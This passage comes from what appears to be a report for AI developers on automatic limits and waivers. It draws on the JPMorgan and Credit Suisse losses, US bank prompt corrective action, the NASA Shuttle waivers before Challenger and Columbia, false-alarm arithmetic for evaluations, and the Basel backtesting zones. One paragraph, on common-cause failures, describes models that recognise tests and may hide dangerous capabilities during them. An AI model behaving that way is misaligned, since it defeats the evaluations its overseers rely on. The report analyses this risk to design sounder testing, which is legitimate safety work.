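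Another measure came very close to the eventual loss. In late February, a model the bank used to calculate its capital requirements estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. This was a worst-case estimate, so its closeness to the final loss was partly luck. The office's market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", and nobody outside the office made him justify that view before trading continued.

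The traders also influenced the figures the bank used to judge them, by valuing their positions more generously as losses grew. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. The traders kept adding to the portfolio until 23 March, when Ina Drew, the head of the office, told them to stop. The portfolio had lost roughly $700 million by the end of that month, so most of the losses came later, as prices moved against a position too large to sell quickly.

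JPMorgan's process would have satisfied much of Appendix D. The bank identified the breaches and reported them to the right people and to the OCC, which did not follow up. Anyone asked in January to explain in writing how the breaches would be resolved could truthfully have said that a new model was coming. The bank imposed consequences only after the loss, when it reclaimed pay from those responsible and halved Dimon's pay for the year. A rule barring new purchases during a breach would have kept the portfolio near its January size, unless the bank had used the new model to get around that rule too.

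### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, made huge bets on a few share prices through *swaps*, contracts under which a bank holds the shares and passes on the gains and losses. The bank takes a deposit, called margin, as protection. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse held too little margin and lost about $5.5 billion.

The bank's board set up a special committee of four directors, which hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The firm spent three months on the review and interviewed more than 80 people, including current and former staff. Its report (Paul, Weiss, 2021) was harsh, even though the bank had commissioned and paid for it. According to Bloomberg, the lawyers concluded that the bank's systems had identified the risks and that the unit serving Archegos had "systematically ignored" them.

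In 2020, Credit Suisse's estimate of how much it could lose to Archegos was more than ten times its limit for the client. Staff in the risk department raised the breaches, and the unit serving Archegos knew about them. A committee that oversaw risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021. But the bank's senior management did not know the size of the exposure until Archegos collapsed (Hetzner, 2021, *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*).

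Lawyers investigating Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos found a "failure to control limit excesses" in both lines of defence, the business unit and the risk department that was supposed to check it (Moharkan, 2021, *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?*). The unit had two co-heads, and each thought the other was responsible for the business with Archegos, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*. Reporting a breach to the head of a business does little if nobody accepts that role.

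Credit Suisse had earlier let Archegos post less margin. As a remedy, risk staff wanted to move the client to *dynamic margining*, under which the deposit rises automatically as a portfolio becomes riskier or more concentrated. This would have replaced a repeated argument with a rule. The committee backed the idea in September 2020, but the business unit did not send Archegos a proposal until February 2021. Archegos put off discussing it and cancelled several calls about it in the last week before the default.

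Credit Suisse was entitled to demand more margin from Archegos, but it kept negotiating. According to Euromoney, the business was more afraid of losing the client than of the risk the client brought. Yet the bank earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020, well under 1 per cent of what it lost the next year. So the people handling a breach may give way over modest sums if those sums matter to their own unit.

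In the days before the collapse, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion in collateral, most of which the contracts required because the shares had risen. It also let Archegos add about $1.5 billion of new positions in the final fortnight, although it charged more margin on them than before. The bank could have refused those trades without breaking a contract or selling any shares.

The best objection to making every limit hard is that forced cuts have costs. A bank that must sell a large holding at once pushes the price down and may turn a paper loss into a real one, and several banks with the same rule could all sell together. In the Archegos case, though, banks that sold quickly after the default, such as Goldman Sachs, lost little, while Credit Suisse sold more slowly and lost more. A rule against adding risk during a breach would not force any sales. Managers would keep their discretion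 over the existing position, where it is most useful, but not over additions, where it did the most harm at both banks.

Credit Suisse ousted nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, Bloomberg reports. These penalties were severe for a Swiss bank and probably frightened managers elsewhere, but they came after the bank had lost the money.

### Prompt corrective action

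In the 1980s, US regulators allowed hundreds of insolvent savings institutions to stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took bigger risks with insured deposits and lost more. The clean-up cost taxpayers over $120 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that took away much of the regulators' discretion. One section, the basis for Appendix D, lets regulators set standards for how banks manage themselves. The section before it, known as *prompt corrective action*, ties penalties to how much capital a bank has left.

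Regulators sort banks into five categories using several ratios. The two simplest are the leverage ratio, which is roughly capital divided by total assets, and the total risk-based ratio, which gives a safe asset such as a Treasury bond less weight than a risky loan. A bank falls into the lowest category that any of its ratios indicates.

| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | What follows |
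|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | Needs a regulator's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | Must file a plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; can't pay dividends; needs approval for acquisitions and new branches; faces limits on growth |
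| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | Regulator must also take at least one stronger step, such as forcing a share sale or merger, or replacing managers; executives' bonuses need approval |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | Regulator must close the bank or take it over within 90 days, subject to a written exception |

Tangible equity is roughly a bank's capital minus assets, such as goodwill, that would be worth little in a failure. When a bank is in the second-lowest category, the regulator must act but can choose which step to take. It can also treat a bank as one category lower when it finds unsafe practices, so it has discretion to be stricter than the ratios require.

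The *90-day rule* is the nearest thing in banking to a reactor's shutdown deadline. Once a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, its regulator has 90 days to appoint either a receiver, who sells or winds up the bank, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. The regulator can take a different action only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again.

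The exception is also temporary. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. To avoid that, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must both certify that the bank is viable, and the bank must meet conditions such as having a positive net worth and improving earnings. Officials who want to spare a bank under the 90-day rule have to make the case for doing so, get another agency to agree, and repeat the process three months later, whereas at Davis-Besse the NRC's staff had to make the case for shutting the plant.

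### How well the ladder worked

Prompt corrective action seemed to work in the 1990s. In a 2001 study, Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks near or below the thresholds raised their capital ratios after the law passed, without taking offsetting risks. The strong economy also made it easier for banks to raise capital, though Aggarwal and Jacques tried to allow for such influences. A rule of this kind can have much of its effect before anyone breaches it, because managers know exactly what will happen at the 4 per cent threshold.

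The 2008 crisis went much worse, with more than 300 insured banks failing in three years. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Relative to their size, banks that had passed through its categories before failing cost the fund about as much as failed banks that had not. The main reason was probably not that regulators broke the rules, since an earlier GAO audit had found that they generally took the required steps.

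The GAO blamed the indicator, because capital falls only after a bank has admitted its losses, and by then the bad loans are years old. It found that weak earnings, bad loans and heavy concentration in one kind of lending gave earlier warning. The lower capital categories are also close together. A hypothetical bank with $10 billion of assets and $400 million of capital has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent and is adequately capitalised. If it loses $110 million, it is significantly undercapitalised. If it loses another $90 million, its ratio falls to 2 per cent and the 90-day clock starts. A bank full of failing property loans can lose that much within two or three quarters, perhaps before regulators have approved its plan to restore capital.

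The ratio also depends on when a bank counts its capital and its losses. IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, needed $18 million to remain well capitalised at the end of March 2008. Its parent paid the money in May, and an official at its regulator let the bank record it as if it had arrived in March. IndyMac failed that July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion, and the Treasury's inspector general later exposed the backdating. Losing well-capitalised status would have had automatic consequences, which created pressure to adjust the measurement.

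Silicon Valley Bank never fell below the first capital threshold. It was still well capitalised on paper when it failed in March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Rising interest rates had left its bonds worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a loss nearly as large as its equity. Accounting rules allowed the bank to ignore that loss because it planned to hold the bonds until they matured.

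The Federal Reserve's review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, published the following month, found that the bank had repeatedly breached its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022, the bank dealt with the breaches by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This lowered its measured risk without changing its holdings, much as had happened at JPMorgan ten years earlier. Fed supervisors had also sent the bank formal warnings, and 31 of them were still open when it collapsed. None of those warnings led automatically to a penalty.

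In 2024, the GAO suggested that Congress consider adding triggers that don't depend on capital, so that regulators would have to act on unsafe practices before those practices reduced a bank's capital. These triggers are hard to choose. An automatic penalty tied to Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate limit could have taken effect years before the bank failed. But the bank calculated its own interest-rate risk, using its own assumption about how long customers would stay, so someone outside the bank would have had to approve any change to that assumption for the trigger to work.

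## Waivers before the Challenger and Columbia losses

NASA lost two Space Shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. NASA had seen the fault behind each accident on earlier flights. Unlike a bank's trading limits, its rules set a fixed response to such faults, which was to keep the Shuttle on the ground. But managers kept the Shuttle flying by granting exceptions or by classifying the fault as something the rules didn't cover.

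### Three rules that could stop a launch

Accounts of the Challenger accident often confuse three kinds of rule.

*Launch commit criteria* were limits that controllers checked during the countdown, on matters such as the weather and the temperature of equipment.

A *launch constraint* was an unsolved problem that blocked the next flight. Under a 1980 letter from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Shuttle's booster rockets, every open problem with a critical part was a constraint until engineers had solved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight.

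A *waiver of a design requirement* covered the hardware itself. NASA required most Shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning the mission could still end safely after one failure. Engineers labelled a part Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if it had a backup. NASA needed a waiver to use a Criticality 1 part.

All three appear in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986).

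| Rule | When NASA applied it | Who could set it aside | Role in the Challenger accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch commit criteria | During the countdown | Senior Shuttle managers, at least for advisory criteria | No criterion for the temperature of the booster joints |
| Launch constraint | Before each flight | The manager of the booster project | Imposed in July 1985 and waived for six flights |
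| Design requirement | When engineers classified a part | NASA headquarters | Waived for the booster joints in March 1983 |

### The joint that lost its backup

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster in segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, called a *field joint*, against the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup. In a 1977 pressure test, the metal around the rings bent apart, although the designers had expected it to close up. A Marshall engineer reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable".

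NASA nevertheless classed the joint as 1R in November 1980, while acknowledging in the entry that nobody could verify the second ring once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they couldn't count on the ring beyond that point, and in December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1.

The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so NASA needed a waiver to keep using it. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the Shuttle's sixth flight. Two managers indicated in interviews with the commission that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and said the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

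NASA does not appear to have set a deadline for fixing the joint or reviewing the waiver. Several managers still thought the second ring would work unless the parts fit badly, but they didn't write that assumption into the waiver, where the engineers who disagreed could have challenged it. Staff were still labelling the joint 1R in problem reports five weeks after the accident, so anyone reading them would have thought the joint had a backup.

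NASA had meanwhile loosened its standard for damage to the rings. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch them, but on the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol later calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5 per cent as grounds for flying with some erosion.

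### Six waivers in a row

In April 1985, a Shuttle flew with a ring that never sealed in a *nozzle joint*, which attaches the rocket's nozzle to its casing. Gas eroded the ring by 0.171 inches and the backup ring, which did hold, by 0.032 inches. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights. In this report's terms for AI developers, his waivers were overrides because they followed a recorded breach.

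The 1980 letter required good reason to conclude that the problem would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy applied a looser test. He told the commission that a constraint meant he had to "address" the latest damage at the flight readiness review, a formal meeting before each launch, and show that it fell within past experience. Each damaged ring therefore made it easier to accept the next one. The nozzle rings showed heat effects or erosion on five of the six flights, so the test in the letter should have grounded the Shuttle.

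Mulloy also relied on a remedy that probably made the problem worse. Engineers blamed the April failure on a leak test that could miss a faulty ring, so they doubled the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The Rogers Commission found damage to nozzle rings on 12 per cent of flights before NASA began raising the pressure, 56 per cent at the intermediate setting and 88 per cent at the highest.

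NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the Shuttle programme's managers in Houston, but it didn't. Neither Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who chaired the final review, knew about the constraint or the waivers when Aldrich cleared Challenger to fly. Headquarters did know about the erosion, because Marshall and Thiokol had described every case in a briefing in August 1985 and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch.

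The constraint also covered the wrong joint. It applied to the nozzle joint, which officially had a backup, and not to the field joint, which officially had none and whose failure destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't put a constraint on the field joint as well. He said he hadn't really thought about it, then reasoned that the damage to a backup ring in the nozzle joint had seemed more serious. The commission calculated that if a field joint exceeded its predicted erosion by the same proportion as the nozzle joint had, its ring would lose 0.225 inches, while the deepest cut a ring had survived in tests was 0.125 inches.

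In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked why, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake and that he still considered the constraint in force and waived. Challenger launched five days after the closure, although no seventh waiver was on record.

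### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest previous launch, with joints at 53°F, had produced the worst leak of hot gas past a field joint's first ring. In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

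Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion the night before a launch, and that it might keep NASA from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two of their engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended launching.

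Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready, but according to testimony in the Rogers Commission report, the burden of proof was reversed during the call. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund said. His engineers could not prove this because they had little data on O-rings at low temperatures.

NASA had enough data to justify a temperature limit before the Challenger launch. The night before, managers compared only the flights with damaged field joints, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. Nobody had made this comparison earlier, when NASA could have used it to set a limit without a launch waiting.

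Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about the argument. He considered it a matter for his own level, since Thiokol's concern did not involve a violation of any launch commit criterion and there was "no waiver required". He did phone Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to report that the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the spent boosters, was outside a written criterion. Aldrich accepted the risk of losing some parachutes. The next morning, a crew inspecting the launch pad for ice measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster, the one that failed. They didn't report it because no criterion covered surface temperatures.

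The written criterion for recovering parachutes was only advisory, but it prompted a late-night call to the programme manager. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. Somebody might have waived a written temperature criterion too, as Mulloy had waived the constraint, but the waiver would probably have reached people who had not spent the evening arguing with Thiokol.

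### Foam strikes before Columbia

The Shuttle's external tank carried very cold fuel under insulating foam. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Technicians repaired damaged heat-resistant tiles after each landing, and managers came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem.

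In October 2002, a piece of foam broke away from the struts that held the Shuttle Atlantis to its tank and dented one of its boosters. Managers had classed every earlier known foam loss from that spot as an *in-flight anomaly*, a problem that NASA had to resolve before the next flight. This time they assigned engineers an "action" to find the cause and report back. This put no constraint on the next flight, so managers didn't need a waiver to launch. The report was due on 5 December, although the next flight was scheduled for November, and managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's mission in January.

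To clear the next flight, managers accepted roughly this argument:

1. Foam had never caused damage that endangered a Shuttle, in more than 110 flights.
2. The tank's design, the workers and their methods of applying the foam had not changed.
3. The chance of losing foam was therefore no higher or lower than before, and the tank was safe to fly with no added risk.

The third step shows at most that the risk was the same as before, and that risk may always have been high. If each flight carried a 1 in 40 chance of a fatal foam strike, a programme would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing 110 flights without one, since (39/40)¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.06. A run that long therefore can't rule out a risk that few people would accept.

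Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the same spot hit the left wing and broke its heat protection. During the flight Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reviewed the October argument and called it "lousy" in an email. Reopening the question might have forced her to delay the next launch, which she was due to help manage. Engineers wanted the wing photographed in orbit, but managers did not pursue the idea. The board found that the engineers were required to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been in 1986.

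NASA's leaders wanted to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. To meet that date, the programme had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that the board found NASA had cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s.

By 2003, NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 (77 per cent) of the Shuttle's 4,222 items in the two most serious categories, Criticality 1 and 1R. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36 per cent of those waivers, at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years. Many may have been reasonable, since engineers can't give every part of a spacecraft a backup. But a waiver from the early 1990s was based on what engineers knew then, and NASA had no routine way to check whether that reasoning was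 still valid.

NASA told investigators that any employee could stop work at the first sign of trouble, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety personnel often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

### Drift or a deliberate trade

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, called the pattern *the normalization of deviance*. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a process in which what was anomalous "incrementally became redefined as normal". Engineers find something unexpected, study it and conclude that they can live with it. They then compare the next anomaly with the one they accepted, not with the original design. Each step can seem reasonable to honest people, who may follow every procedure. Vaughan found that apparent rule violations, including the waivers, conformed to NASA's rules,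 according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

The rival explanation is that managers knew they were trading safety for schedule. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Only the first possibility supports this explanation, because managers who should have known may have fooled themselves.

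Some of the evidence suggests that managers deliberately traded safety for schedule. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer, against their own engineers' views. Thiokol asked to mark an unsolved problem as closed because Marshall wanted old entries cleared. Ham recognised that an argument was bad but did not challenge it. Schedule clearly influenced these decisions, even if nobody involved expected anyone to die.

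Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better. Mulloy imposed the constraint himself, which would be odd if he were trying to hide the problem, and he defended his waivers at the hearings. Hardy wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Managers who believed the seals were likely to fail would have had little to gain by launching, since an accident would delay the programme far longer than waiting for warm weather. The accepted erosion grew from none to 0.090 inches, which also looks like people judging each increase against what they had already accepted.

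Columbia is weaker independent support for Vaughan's theory than it may seem, because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. But the record of the foam decisions doesn't depend on that chapter. Most plausibly, drift made the danger seem ordinary and the schedule discouraged anyone from reexamining it. Replacing the managers would probably not have been enough, because their successors would have inherited the same waivers and deadlines.

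### Who may grant a waiver now

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a policy on imposing and lifting launch constraints. The Columbia board went further and proposed an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, that would own the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and be the only body able to grant waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick.

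In 2005, NASA gave its chief engineer this role, exercised through named engineers. The next year it reorganised the system to give engineers, safety specialists and medical staff at each NASA centre their own line of authority, separate from the programmes they checked. NASA's 2021 rules for managing space flight programmes, which it may have revised since, keep that separation. If a programme manager wants to accept a safety risk, the relevant technical authority must formally agree. When the risk is to people's lives, the people taking it, or someone speaking for them, must also consent. But the programme manager still accepts the risk, whereas the board had wanted the technical authority to make that decision alone.

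Disputes can go up to the head of NASA, as one did in June 2006. Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both declined to endorse the launch of Discovery because foam might still come off parts of its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that he was right. But he knew about the objections and signed for the decision himself, whereas in 1986 Moore and Aldrich did not know there was an objection.

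### Keeping waivers from becoming routine

A waiver should expire, so that someone has to justify it again. NASA's waiver for the booster joint apparently had no end date. But the constraint waivers each covered only one flight, and Mulloy renewed the exception five times. An expiry date helps only if renewal requires new evidence, such as progress on a fix, and work stops without a renewal. Under such a rule, Marshall's mistaken entry in January 1986 would have blocked the launch, because nobody had signed a waiver for Challenger.

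Somebody also needs to count the waivers and report the total to people senior to those who grant them. Mulloy had waived the constraint six times, and Aldrich and Moore didn't know about any of the waivers. An organisation can also limit the number, so that a third consecutive waiver of the same rule goes automatically to a more senior body. For an AI developer, the number of required tests that managers have waived would be a useful control indicator, and much easier to measure than the danger of a model.

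The person who approves a waiver should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready, and Ham for helping to launch the next mission. The approver also needs to hear from engineers who disagree. Weeks worked at headquarters, well away from the booster project, but he signed the waiver because he thought the boosters were among the safest parts of the Shuttle. The Marshall engineers who had warned about the joint since 1977 could have given him the opposing view. A written override of an automatic pause needs both protections.

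These protections take time. Reviewing 3,233 waivers once a year would have meant about 13 every working day, and reviewers working at that pace would probably have approved nearly all of them. So many waivers can also mean that a rule doesn't fit the machine. NASA could have applied the fail-safe requirement only to parts it was prepared to ground the Shuttle over, and kept waivers rare enough for someone to read each one properly.

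## False alarms and the cost of automatic pauses

The worn O-rings on the Shuttle's boosters and the position that JPMorgan's traders built up in London were real dangers. Other breaches are *false alarms*, in which the indicator crosses its limit although the danger it stands for is absent. An organisation that stops work automatically loses time to these too, and every needless stop gives its staff a legitimate reason to want the rule removed.

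### Why most breaches can be false

Suppose AI developers test 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. The test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones.

1. Among the 20 dangerous models, the test flags 18 and misses 2.
2. Among the 980 safe models, it flags 49.
3. The developers therefore record 67 breaches, of which 18, or about 27 per cent, are real.

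Nearly three in four breaches are false alarms, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. The test is still informative, since a breach raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2 per cent to 27 per cent, and a pass lowers it to about 0.2 per cent.

In general, if a share *b* of models is dangerous, and the test catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, the chance that a breach is real is

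b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

If 20 per cent of models were dangerous, 82 per cent of breaches would be real. If the share were still 2 per cent but the test flagged only 1 per cent of safe models, 65 per cent of breaches would be real. Nobody knows *b*, the share of dangerous models, for frontier AI. It will probably rise as models become more capable, and a larger share of breaches would then be real with the same test.

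### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause costs some amount *C* whether or not the model is dangerous. Carrying on costs nothing if the model is safe, but leads to harm *H* if it isn't. If the chance of danger is *p*, the expected harm from carrying on is *p* × *H*. The pause is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or

p > C / H.

If a two-week delay costs $50 million and prevents $500 million of damage, the company should pause whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. A 27 per cent chance is well above that, so pausing is justified even though most pauses will prove unnecessary. If the delay costs $200 million, the chance must be above 40 per cent, so one breach isn't enough to justify a pause.

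*H* is the harm that the pause prevents, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. If the company can't fix anything in two weeks, the pause only delays the danger by two weeks. If a careless rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, pausing may prevent very little harm, which is Anthropic's argument against promising to stop if its rivals don't.

A company can often apply the rule without knowing how common dangerous models are. The test in the example flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones, so a breach multiplies the odds of danger by 18. Suppose the loss from a pause is 1 per cent of the harm it prevents when the model is dangerous. A pause is then worthwhile if the odds of danger are at least 1 to 99, and a breach raises them to that level from 1 to 1,782. The company should therefore pause after a breach even if only about one model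 in 1,800 is dangerous. Two managers who disagree about whether the true figure is one in 50 or one in 1,000 can still agree to pause.

They will find it harder to agree two weeks before a launch, when the sales department can put a number on *C* but *p* and *H* are still matters of opinion.

### Twenty indicators and two-out-of-three voting

Developers usually track several indicators. If a company tracks 20, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and independent errors, a safe model has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of staying under every limit. A company that stops for any breach would therefore stop about 64 per cent of safe models, although each limit might look reasonable to the team that set it.

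The company could require stronger evidence before declaring a breach on any indicator. To bring the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5 per cent, it would need to cut the rate on each indicator to about 0.26 per cent, and a noisy test set to that rate would miss many dangerous models.

Nuclear engineers use voting instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor protection system with four sensors in two pairs. The reactor shuts down only if at least one sensor in each pair detects a problem or fails. Other systems use two-out-of-three voting, in which any two of three sensors can trigger the shutdown. If each of three independent tests has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance that at least two wrongly flag a safe model is

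3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

The chance of catching a dangerous model rises to 97 per cent, by the same calculation with 90 per cent in place of 5 per cent. The table compares several voting rules, again assuming that 2 per cent of models are dangerous.

| What counts as a breach | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models caught | Breaches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 90% | 27% |
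| Either of two tests | 9.8% | 99% | 17% |
| Both of two tests | 0.25% | 81% | 87% |
| Any two of three tests | 0.7% | 97% | 73% |
| One from each of two pairs | 1.0% | 98% | 68% |

Two-out-of-three voting produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than a single test, but it requires running three tests. If the company used it for all 20 indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm on a safe model would fall from 64 per cent to about 14 per cent.

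In the reactor system, a failed sensor counts as a vote to shut down. Under two-out-of-three voting, one failed sensor would let either of the other two stop the plant alone. False alarms then become much more likely, which gives the operators a strong reason to repair the sensor quickly. An AI developer could count a skipped or unfinished test as a vote for a breach. Skipping a test would then make a pause more likely, whereas FirstEnergy benefited at Davis-Besse from not having looked.

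### Errors with a common cause

The voting calculations assume that each test makes its mistakes independently. If all three tests always go wrong together, voting gains nothing, and the company still flags 5 per cent of safe models and catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones. Even partial overlap removes much of the benefit. Suppose half of each test's false alarms come from one cause that affects all three, such as a bug in a shared grading program. Two-out-of-three voting then has a false alarm rate of about 2.7 per cent, nearly four times the figure for independent tests.

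A common cause can also stop a safety system from acting. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically when its protection system sent the signal. The NRC's *Issue 75* traces both failures to the two breakers that should have cut the power. Improper maintenance had worn out the same part in each, so having two breakers didn't help, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Koshy, of the NRC, describes another plant where a voltage spike knocked out two of four backup power supplies. The other two were vulnerable to the same fault and survived by luck.

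The voting equipment can fail too. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* examines a turbine that shut down after one of its three controllers failed, although two-out-of-three voting should have kept it running. Voting works only while the controllers stay synchronised and can communicate. Otherwise the system shuts down, halting production.

For AI developers, the most worrying common cause of failure is a model that recognises when it is being tested. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He expects later Astra models to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course. If such a model hides a danger during tests, three tests would miss it as easily as one, so adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. The company would also need a vote from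 a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does in ordinary work.

### The Basel traffic light

Bank regulators faced the problem of noisy indicators in the 1990s, when they began letting banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank saves money if its model understates risk, so regulators needed a way to catch bad models without punishing banks for bad luck. The Basel Committee, a group of national bank supervisors, set out its solution in the *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

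Each day, the bank's model estimates value-at-risk, here the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. Every quarter, the bank counts its *exceptions*, the days on which it lost more than the estimate, over the past 250 trading days (about a year). A sound model averages 2.5 exceptions, but an unlucky year might bring five or six.

The committee calculated how often sound and unsound models would produce each number of exceptions and concluded that no single limit would work. A limit low enough to catch most bad models would also catch many good ones. It therefore set three zones: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The committee's figures give these chances, assuming that each day is independent:

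| Days the model's estimate really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (a sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The penalty grows with the number of exceptions. The bank multiplies its model's risk estimate by at least 3 to get its capital requirement. Five exceptions add 0.40 to the multiplier, and each further exception adds more, up to 0.85 for nine. Ten or more add 1, which raises the requirement by a third. The committee chose 0.40 because five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98 per cent of days. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, the loss that covers 99 per cent of days is about 1.14 times the one that covers 98, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.4 to make up the difference.

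In the yellow zone, the increase applies unless the bank can show that it isn't warranted, for instance because one burst of market turbulence caused the exceptions. In the red zone, the increase is automatic. The committee allowed for a waiver if markets changed abruptly, since ten bad days might then share one cause and not be independent, but only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

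The base-rate formula supports this division. Suppose one bank in ten has a model that covers only 97 per cent of days, and the rest have sound models. About 40 per cent of the models in the yellow zone would then be bad, so the regulator has good reason to hear from the bank. In the red zone, about 99 per cent would be bad, and a hearing would rarely change the regulator's conclusion.

The version now in force, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the zones and nearly the same proportional penalties but renames the yellow zone amber. It also tests individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must calculate its capital by a standard formula instead of its own model. A day with a missing profit figure or risk estimate counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out data.

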